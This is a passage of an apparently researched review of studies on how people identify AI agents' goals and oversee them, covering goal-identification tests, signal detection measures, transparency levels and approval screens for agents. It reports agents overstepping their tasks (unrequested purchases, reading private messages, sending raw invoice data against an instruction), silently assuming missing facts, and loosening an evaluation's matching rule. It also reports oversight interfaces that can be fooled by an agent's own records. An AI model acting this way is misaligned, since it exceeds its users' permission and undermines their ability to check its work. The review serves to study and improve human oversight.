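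Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, argue that agents need to talk with users about what they want, because behaviour doesn't always reveal it. Someone who skips exercise may have lost interest, need more encouragement or be bored with the schedule. In their example, the agent asks a user whether he is still motivated, and he says he is but wants more variety and asks for swimming. The researchers showed focus groups examples of misalignment with matching dialogues, and used their reactions to suggest how to design such conversations. The study collected opinions of the idea but didn't measure whether the dialogues made an agent serve its users better.

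Robots that learn from demonstrations face the same ambiguity. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The researchers model the probability of a demonstration as proportional to

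exp(sum over features of attention × importance × feature value)

If the person pays no attention to the laptop, its importance drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations contain no information about it.

Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, and compares this variation with simulated demonstrations that either pursued or ignored each feature. The robot then names the most likely gap ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. When it updates its reward function, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

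Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They knew all four objectives: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, avoid electronics, and avoid people. The results table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's movements. A change of 1 would span the full range from worst to best.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in quality |
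|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently move | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the gain was only about 2% of the range. The gain also depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave old and new demonstrations equal weight for every feature, quality fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot in the other two conditions would not have the information to justify that weighting, since it can't assume that people concentrated on a feature it never mentioned.

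People who watched the robot's current movement often misidentified which feature it had failed to learn, even though they knew all four objectives. Naming the feature directed their attention to the right problem but did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot move, and two preferred no guidance.

In this study, the researchers made sure the robot always named the correct feature. In ordinary use, the robot would have to identify that feature itself, which they tested only in simulation. In simulations with extra objects on the table, a language model first removed features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The robot might therefore never ask a user about an unusual concern.

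## Testing whether users can tell what an agent is trying to do

An explanation has taught people an agent's objective only if they can then recognise that objective, but researchers rarely check this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study. Some user studies collect only opinions. For example, the human part of the evaluation in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) relied on whether experts found causal graphs useful for inspecting an agent's strategies in a war game.

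### What the usual measures leave out

A prediction of an agent's next action can be checked, unlike a rating of satisfaction or trust, but one action can serve several aims. Gyevnar and Towers describe a small game in which a soldier moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. Someone who predicted that move could still believe the soldier only wants to kill skeletons, or wants to die as soon as possible, since either aim could also lead it towards the danger. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a single action may reveal very little about that goal.

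Gajcin and Dusparic measured both kinds of knowledge when they tested their method, RACCER, on 121 people. Participants saw explanations of two agents that had to shoot a dragon. One agent walked around walls to keep its costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. People who saw RACCER's explanations predicted 76% of the agents' actions, compared with 71% for those who saw an older method's explanations (p = 0.02). They also rated the explanations as more useful and complete. But when asked which agent they would choose to save money and which to save time, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the other group and 50% expected from guessing.

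Goal identification directly tests whether people know an agent's goal. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, show people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask them to pick its goal from a list. The explanation can't state the goal, because people would read off the answer. The test therefore suits forecasts, clips and charts better than purpose explanations such as "to protect the villager", where the main uncertainty is whether the statement is true. Researchers could also ask about an intermediate goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true intermediate goal.

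*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments about food that revealed another weakness of prediction tests. In one, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate of food as high in fat. In the other, 102 people classified the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations either showed similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

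| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this explanation when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| People who preferred it when deciding for themselves | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions of their own when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, and people who made their own decisions preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can skip them when making their own decisions. Asking people to identify an agent's goal also makes them study the explanation, so this kind of test may overstate what a busy user would notice about the agent's aims.

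### Four Ms. Pacman agents

Towers and colleagues used goal identification to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained agents to play *Ms. Pacman*, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Energy pills briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them too. Each agent had its own reward function:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
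- **Survive:** 0.5 points for each time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** a loss of 0.5 points for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included the last agent to find out whether people could recognise an aim that seems irrational to them. The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a situation in the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

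| Explanation | Medium | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | Video | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 time steps | Text and chart | 34.9% | 9 |
| Description of the next action | Text | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | Image | 22.5% | 5 |

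If everyone had guessed, each method would probably have scored between about 21% and 29%, and about five people would have got at least three answers right. Saliency maps and next-action descriptions both scored within that range. The two methods that deal with the agent's future scored highest, but the results for individual goals make this pattern less convincing.

The reward forecasts come from the method that splits a Q-value into time steps. They worked well only for the agent trained to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. Accuracy for the other three agents averaged about 30%. The agent trained to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Giving it a positive reward for each life lost would have produced much the same aim without the minus sign.

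People recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts from its clips 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5%. They mistook the second agent for the first about as often as they identified it correctly, probably because the two strategies overlap. Of the 100 answers about clips of the agent trained to die, 45 were correct, 28 were "eat pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survive". So even with the most successful kind of explanation, people credited this agent with a sensible goal slightly more often than they identified its actual one.

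With next-action descriptions, people correctly identified the "survive" agent 46.5% of the time, but this may partly reflect how often they chose that answer. They gave it for 144 of 400 questions, although it was right for only 100, and they were correct only about a third of the times they gave it. Someone who always answered "survive" would identify that agent every time without learning anything from the explanations. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. Such a bias would be a serious problem for anyone who had to spot a harmful aim.

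With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often identified the dot-eater and the survivor as the agent that ate pills and ghosts, that agent as the survivor, and the agent trained to die as the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the features the network relies on and those people consider relevant to each goal. A ghost is relevant whether an agent's goal is to avoid it, eat it or be caught by it, so highlighting the ghost doesn't show which agent it is. However, the pattern might be luck, since random guessing would make a wrong answer the most common one for all four agents about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The strongest single case for a real effect is the agent trained to die, which 37 of 100 answers identified as the dot-eater.

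The experiment can't show that explaining the future is what helped, because the methods also differed in medium and in how much behaviour they showed. A clip shows a series of actions, and people could infer a goal from these without thinking about what the agent expects. Researchers could isolate the effect of showing the future by comparing the clip with one of the same length that leads up to the current situation. Video alone does not guarantee good results, since people in the motorway study by Septon and colleagues did better with still images and reward bars than with clips.

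The study also had no group without explanations, which Gyevnar and Towers recommend including to reveal guessing and bias. They suggest that a description of the next action can sometimes serve as this baseline. Compared with such descriptions, only the clips did clearly better for most goals.

Answers were marked on the assumption that each agent pursued the goal it was rewarded for. Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable interpretations of an agent's behaviour. The multiple-choice format probably made the task easier than it would be in real use, because the options included goals that participants might not have considered otherwise, such as trying to die.

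### Confidence, ease and understanding

Participants rated their confidence after each answer. After each set of four answers, they also rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The figures for confident answers combine "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Ease | Understanding |
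|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, but only about 38% of those confident answers were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With next-action descriptions, 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right, slightly worse than guessing.

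Ratings alone would have correctly identified the best method but given a misleading picture of the others. People felt that next-action descriptions helped them understand the goal almost as much as clips did, although their accuracy was 24 points lower with the descriptions. They rated reward forecasts lowest for both ease and understanding, even though their accuracy with them was second highest. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, which may be why people felt they also understood the goal.

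Response time was not a much better measure. For three of the methods, correct and incorrect answers took similar time. For next-action descriptions, correct answers took longer (p = 0.029), perhaps because people stopped to imagine how the action could serve each goal. People who spent longer on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate (correlation of 0.325), but careless participants could account for this, because the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. In future, Towers and colleagues would add such checks, ask more questions about each method and describe the explanations more clearly, since some participants found them confusing.

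Other studies have found similar gaps between opinion and performance. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 people answer questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks, but ratings showed only a limited preference for it. Ratings help predict whether people will choose to use an explanation, but they are weak evidence that users know what an agent is trying to do. If a study reports only higher ratings or confidence, its participants may just be more comfortable with a wrong answer.

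### Choosing an agent that suits the user

To judge alignment, a user must identify an agent's goal and work out whether that goal serves their own. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three Pacman agents: one with the game's normal scoring, which favours eating blue ghosts, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one rewarded for staying alive. Some of the 81 participants saw only important moments from each agent's play. Others could also move a slider that gradually changed the picture into a similar one meant to make the agent act differently.

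Participants first chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. Those who saw the new method's altered pictures got 1.65 of the three agents right on average, compared with 0.8 for those who saw no explanations (p = 0.001). They did better even though these pictures changed the agent's action as intended only about half the time in the researchers' own checks.

Participants then had to choose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. The explanations did not significantly improve their choices. Huber and colleagues note that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts. So someone can understand what each agent is trying to do and still choose the wrong one. Explanations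 did not make people more satisfied either, and those who saw pictures from an older method were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none.

### Error rates and rare misalignment

A test of whether users can judge alignment should include systems that do not serve the user's goals, since otherwise a person who approves everything gets a perfect score. It should also have a right answer that does not depend on the participant's opinion. Sukkerd and colleagues met both conditions in their robot trade-off experiment by assigning preferences to participants and giving them misaligned plans half the time.

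*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. Overall accuracy is a sensible starting point, but it can hide how often people miss misaligned plans. If only 5% of plans are misaligned, someone who approves every plan is right 95% of the time. At that rate, the participants in the trade-off experiment would be right only about 88% of the time with explanations, although they would catch most of the misaligned plans.

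Researchers therefore need to report two error rates: how often people approve misaligned plans, and how often they flag aligned ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the supervision of AI as a signal detection task, like watching a radar screen for aircraft. If H is the share of misaligned plans that people flag and F is the share of aligned plans that they flag, then

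sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into standard deviations from 50%, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the threshold measures how much evidence they need before they flag one. In the trade-off experiment's statistical model, H was 75% and F was 11% with explanations, compared with 44% and 32% without. Sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.9, while the threshold stayed at about 0.3. The model assumes that explanations don't shift the threshold, but Sukkerd and colleagues had tested for a shift and found no significant one. The explanations seem to have helped people tell the plans apart instead of just making them more suspicious.

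AI advice can have the opposite effect, changing the threshold without improving sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme, and the shift was largest when the recommendations came with explanations (0.34, compared with 0.19 for recommendations alone). People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but this knowledge did not affect their threshold. If an agent's account of its good intentions similarly led people to approve plans on less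 evidence, measuring only overall accuracy could miss the effect.

Even good error rates can produce mostly false alarms when misalignment is rare. Suppose users check 1,000 plans, of which 50 are misaligned. At the rates from the trade-off experiment, people with explanations would flag 37.5 of the misaligned plans and 104.5 of the 950 aligned ones on average. The share of flags that are right would be

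37.5 / (37.5 + 104.5) = 26%

The result depends heavily on the frequency of misalignment:

| Plans that are misaligned | Correct flags with explanations | Correct flags without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 58% |
| 5% | 26% | 7% |
| 1% | 6% | 1% |

If 5% of plans are misaligned and users catch 75% of those, half of their flags will be right only if they flag no more than about 4% of the aligned plans. Having only 26% of flags be right, or about three false alarms for each real problem, may be acceptable if a flag leads to a one-minute check. If a flag cancels a delivery, users will probably soon stop raising them.

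These calculations assume that people's error rates stay the same as misalignment becomes rarer, but studies of visual search cast doubt on this. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, after a correction for false alarms, people found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data. If alignment judgements work the same way, users would miss more of the misaligned plans, but a larger share of their flags might be right than the table shows.

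Misaligned plans may also be far rarer in real use than in experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets occur well under 1% of the time in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. No comparable figure exists for misaligned plans in general, since their frequency would depend on the agent and the user.

Testing people with misaligned plans at realistic frequencies takes a lot of data. The trade-off experiment collected 297 answers. If 5% of the plans had been misaligned, only about 15 of those answers would have concerned a misaligned plan. Researchers could instead estimate the error rates from a balanced set of plans and then calculate the results for rarer misalignment, as above. They would still need some long sessions with few misaligned plans to find out whether people stay attentive.

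Such sessions should also let people do more than approve or reject. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. Their answers included calling a pharmacist, messaging a colleague and asking the system for more information. Calling the pharmacist is a sensible choice for a doctor who is unsure about a recommended dose, but a test that offers only "approve" and "reject" would record a guess instead.

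## Showing purpose and consequences before a person approves an action

If a lawyer sees the delivery robot's planned route before the robot leaves, there is still time to change it, but if the lawyer only learns at 12:10 that the robot avoided the yard, all that's left is to complain. Researchers first studied approval before an action with people who supervise unmanned vehicles, such as drones and military ground robots, and more recently with people whose language-model agents ask permission before sending a file or spending money.

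### Three levels of transparency

The researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and her colleagues used this idea to list what an agent should tell its operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out the three levels of their model. The table applies these levels to the delivery robot.

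| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "I am taking the packet to the lawyer by the paved street." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "The yard is shorter, but it has cobbles and I avoid jolts." |
| 3 | The results it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty | "I expect to arrive at 12:10 without jolts, or later if the street is busy." |

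Level 1 includes a purpose explanation and level 3 is an outcome explanation. The levels are independent, so designers could show a goal and a forecast without the reasons in between. Including the reasons can help because operators often have information the agent lacks. If an agent reports that it planned around three constraints, an operator who has read the latest intelligence can tell it to ignore one of them. The lawyer could also tell the robot to ignore jolts.

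### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the levels on people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

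Operators performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased, and their workload and response times did not increase. The task resembled an alignment judgement because a competent plan could still conflict with what the commander wanted. But operators could see the missing information, whereas users of everyday agents may not know which facts to compare with a plan.

A second experiment used a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The simplest display showed the robot's goal, location and resources. Other versions added the main reason for its current action, then its predictions, and then its uncertainty. When the display added predictions, people understood the robot's reasons better, anticipated its future state better and trusted it most. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's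 plans, so the experiment did not measure their decisions.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for Australia's defence department. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved operators' performance, but in some experiments by Julia Wright and her colleagues, further information made it worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem behind that work, that operators can become complacent and stop checking an agent's recommendations.

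Findings about showing uncertainty also conflicted. According to Bhaskara, the operators in Mercado's experiment trusted the agent more only when they saw its uncertainty. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) concluded that displaying uncertainty could lower both trust and usability ratings. Lower trust might be the right response to an uncertain plan, so these ratings alone do not show which display is better.

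Later experiments measured more directly how well people used the advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants again chose between two plans for unmanned vehicles, with a recommender that was right 75% of the time. The simpler display roughly matched level 1, and the fuller one covered all three levels. People used the advice more accurately with the fuller display, but information about the recommender's confidence did not help. The benefit of transparency in this research is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment with 73 students and 150 missions, based its sample size on an effect size of 0.43 from the team's earlier studies, which counts as small to medium.

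Even the simplest displays in the supply-robot and recommender experiments included some information about the agent's goals. The results therefore support adding reasons and forecasts to a stated purpose, but do not show how much stating the purpose helps on its own.

In a mission-planning study, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), showing people the information behind the AI's proposed routes made them less likely to rely too much on the AI when it was unreliable, and the team's final performance improved. But their workload also rose, which did not happen with Mercado's operators.

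### Why the next step is not enough

Vehicle operators judged a whole plan at once. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps, and often asks for permission only before a step with outside consequences. The permission prompt typically describes just that step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how approval can go wrong. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Because the user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks ordinary, a sensible person could approve the request and so break their own instruction.

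Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the user has ruled out the recipient. A purpose explanation would not expose the cumulative violation, because "to give the auditor the invoice report" matches what the user wanted, as "to complete the order" did in the case of the repeated payments.

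A complete log of the agent's steps would contain the necessary facts, but the user would have to find the entry about the raw rows and connect it to the attachment.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

To do this work for the user, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It has four parts:

- **The user's request.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word.
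- **The exact action.** It gives the tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them.
- **The combined result.** One statement connects the pending action to the earlier steps. For the invoices, it explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.
- **The evidence.** The screen highlights the earlier steps that support the statement, and the user can open them.

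The statement describes the result without calling it a violation. The user still has to compare it with the restriction.

To produce the statement, the software records what the agent actually does and ignores the agent's own description of it. It also tracks the sources of each file. When the agent creates a new file from several inputs, the new file inherits all their sources:

sources of new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ …

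This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. A file of summary totals would also have the raw rows among its sources, since the agent adds them up. The software therefore has to check how the agent derived the file as well as where the data came from. The phrase "built from raw invoice rows" could also mislead users into rejecting a file that contained only totals.

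The researchers tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones, making 960 decisions in all. The first interface, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result.

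| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals were about 31 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. About 22 of those points came from giving people more information, and only 8 from organising it. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing them. The ledger was probably about 5 seconds faster per decision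 than the log, although both took roughly twice as long as the plain prompt.

People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as they saw more information. The signal detection measures used earlier for misaligned plans separate the ability to tell requests apart from greater caution. Based on the totals in the table, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones, rose from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the ledger. Their threshold for refusing a request fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and then 0.19, which means they also became more willing to refuse. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Where unsafe requests are rare, this greater willingness to refuse would mostly block legitimate work.

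People's confidence matched their accuracy best with the ledger. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong), was 0.143 with the ledger, 0.164 with the log and 0.210 with the plain prompt. Lower is better, and always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25.

The ledger did not help with requests whose problem depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the ledger or the log. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a result that passes through several files. They propose a diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

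In the study, the statements of consequences were always correct. A separate test without participants measured how often the software could find the problem. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and reported too little evidence to decide on the other 6. It was less reliable for cumulative violations (69 of 80) than for local ones (38 of 40), and when part of the record was missing, it found only 51 of the 80 cumulative ones. When a statement is wrong, a user who relies on it could approve an unsafe request with more confidence than someone who had no statement. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice wrong statements, but want to.

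The software can also block actions without asking anyone. In a further test, this cut the share of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks (100 out of 120 instead of 104). Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software should block clear violations and ask people about cases it can't decide, showing them what evidence is missing.

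### Faster checking and false confidence

An interface can make checking easier without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, shows its plan, actions and screenshots, and asks for approval before steps it can't undo.

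In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for children and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. The displays contained plenty of information, but participants found them long and repetitive.

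The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text that cited its sources, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process seemed reasonable. The plan was sensible, but the agent had carried out one of its steps badly.

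For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the agent's detailed record and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
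| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The averages and spreads in the paper's results imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small increase in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the original interface. People who missed an error felt more confident with the new interface. With only 12 participants, all of these effects are very uncertain, including the faster detection.

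One likely cause of the false confidence is that the interface based its check marks on the agent's own record, so it showed a green check mark even when the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. The consent ledger avoids this problem by recording the agent's actions separately. The tasks also differed, since Grunde-McLaughlin's participants judged finished answers, while the ledger's users judged actions before they happened.

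*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern among 36 people who supervised agents. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. How much people check is therefore a poor measure of how well they supervise.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

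People who tire of judging requests could decide in advance which consequences to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

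The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed 10 of them to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

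| | Approve every action | AI review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Setting rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than AI review did, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

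The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

People who chose "never" for a category saw no requests from it, which could explain some of the high approval rate among the rest. This can't be the full explanation, because 60% of all overreach went ahead with rules, compared with 46% with AI review and 40% when people approved every action. Yan's experiment does not identify the cause.

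People were reluctant to choose "never" partly because the categories were so broad. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. But the assistant did not need the only private information it tried to read, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. They could not know in advance that the assistant could do the task without reading private information.

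Participants could see the overreach, such as a $25 lounge pass or a request to read private messages, without working it out from earlier steps. Describing a consequence clearly was therefore not enough to make people refuse it. But refusing may not always have been right. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, but a traveller may be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people allowed that call, while only 7 allowed a public post about the trip. The score measures whether people kept the assistant to its task, which is close to, but not the same as, judging whether it served their goals. Participants were also spending imaginary money.

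People in all three groups felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least. Yan suggests a permission screen should show examples of the actions a rule would send back to the user, so that "ask" does not look like a cautious compromise. Software could also use earlier decisions to suggest narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

### What an approval request should contain

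The four parts of the consent ledger are a reasonable template for an approval request, though the evidence for each part differs.

Restating the user's request gives people something to compare the action with. The same comparison helps software detect violations. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the number of cumulative violations the software found fell from 69 to 30 out of 80, and false alarms on legitimate requests rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning that an action is sensitive could not replace the user's own restriction.

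However, a quotation can't include a requirement the user never stated. The lawyer asked for the packet but may not have mentioned noon. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to reveal such gaps while the agent was still working. Their side panel, Sidecar, lists decisions the agent has made without instructions. In a study with 16 people, it helped them notice what they had left out of their requests but also increased their mental workload.

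In the ledger study, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the details of the action, even without any history. Those details should come from a record of what the software will do. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants believed a statement that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. If the details change after the user approves them, the software should ask for approval again.

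A statement of the combined result can help even when the request was incomplete, provided that it includes the results that matter to the user. Adding the main alternative could help too, as it did in the experiment with misaligned robot routes. For the lawyer, the request might read:

- You asked for: "Bring the contracts to my office."
- Action: take the packet by the paved street.
- Result: it arrives at 12:10 without jolts. Through the yard, it would arrive at 11:55 with some.
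- Evidence: the route map and the estimated time for each stretch.

Links to evidence are useful only if the evidence could show that the statement is wrong. A screenshot of the aquarium's website would look like support for the agent's answer even if it did not show the children's price. So the request should also state what the agent did not find and what it assumed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software, still in development, that picks out the decisions a user ought to check. In one example, an agent evaluating a model's answers stops requiring an exact match and accepts any answer with a similar meaning, which changes what the score means. The method organises the agent's record so that a second AI model can find such decisions and the evidence for them. It improved the results in most tests with eight models, but those tests did not measure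 whether people made better decisions.

People also need more choices than "approve" and "deny". Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to suggest a different action when the agent asked for permission, and the lawyer would want to answer "take the yard". Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism for agents without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. Users may then take the blame for failures that other people's design decisions caused.

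## Whether a stated purpose is the real one

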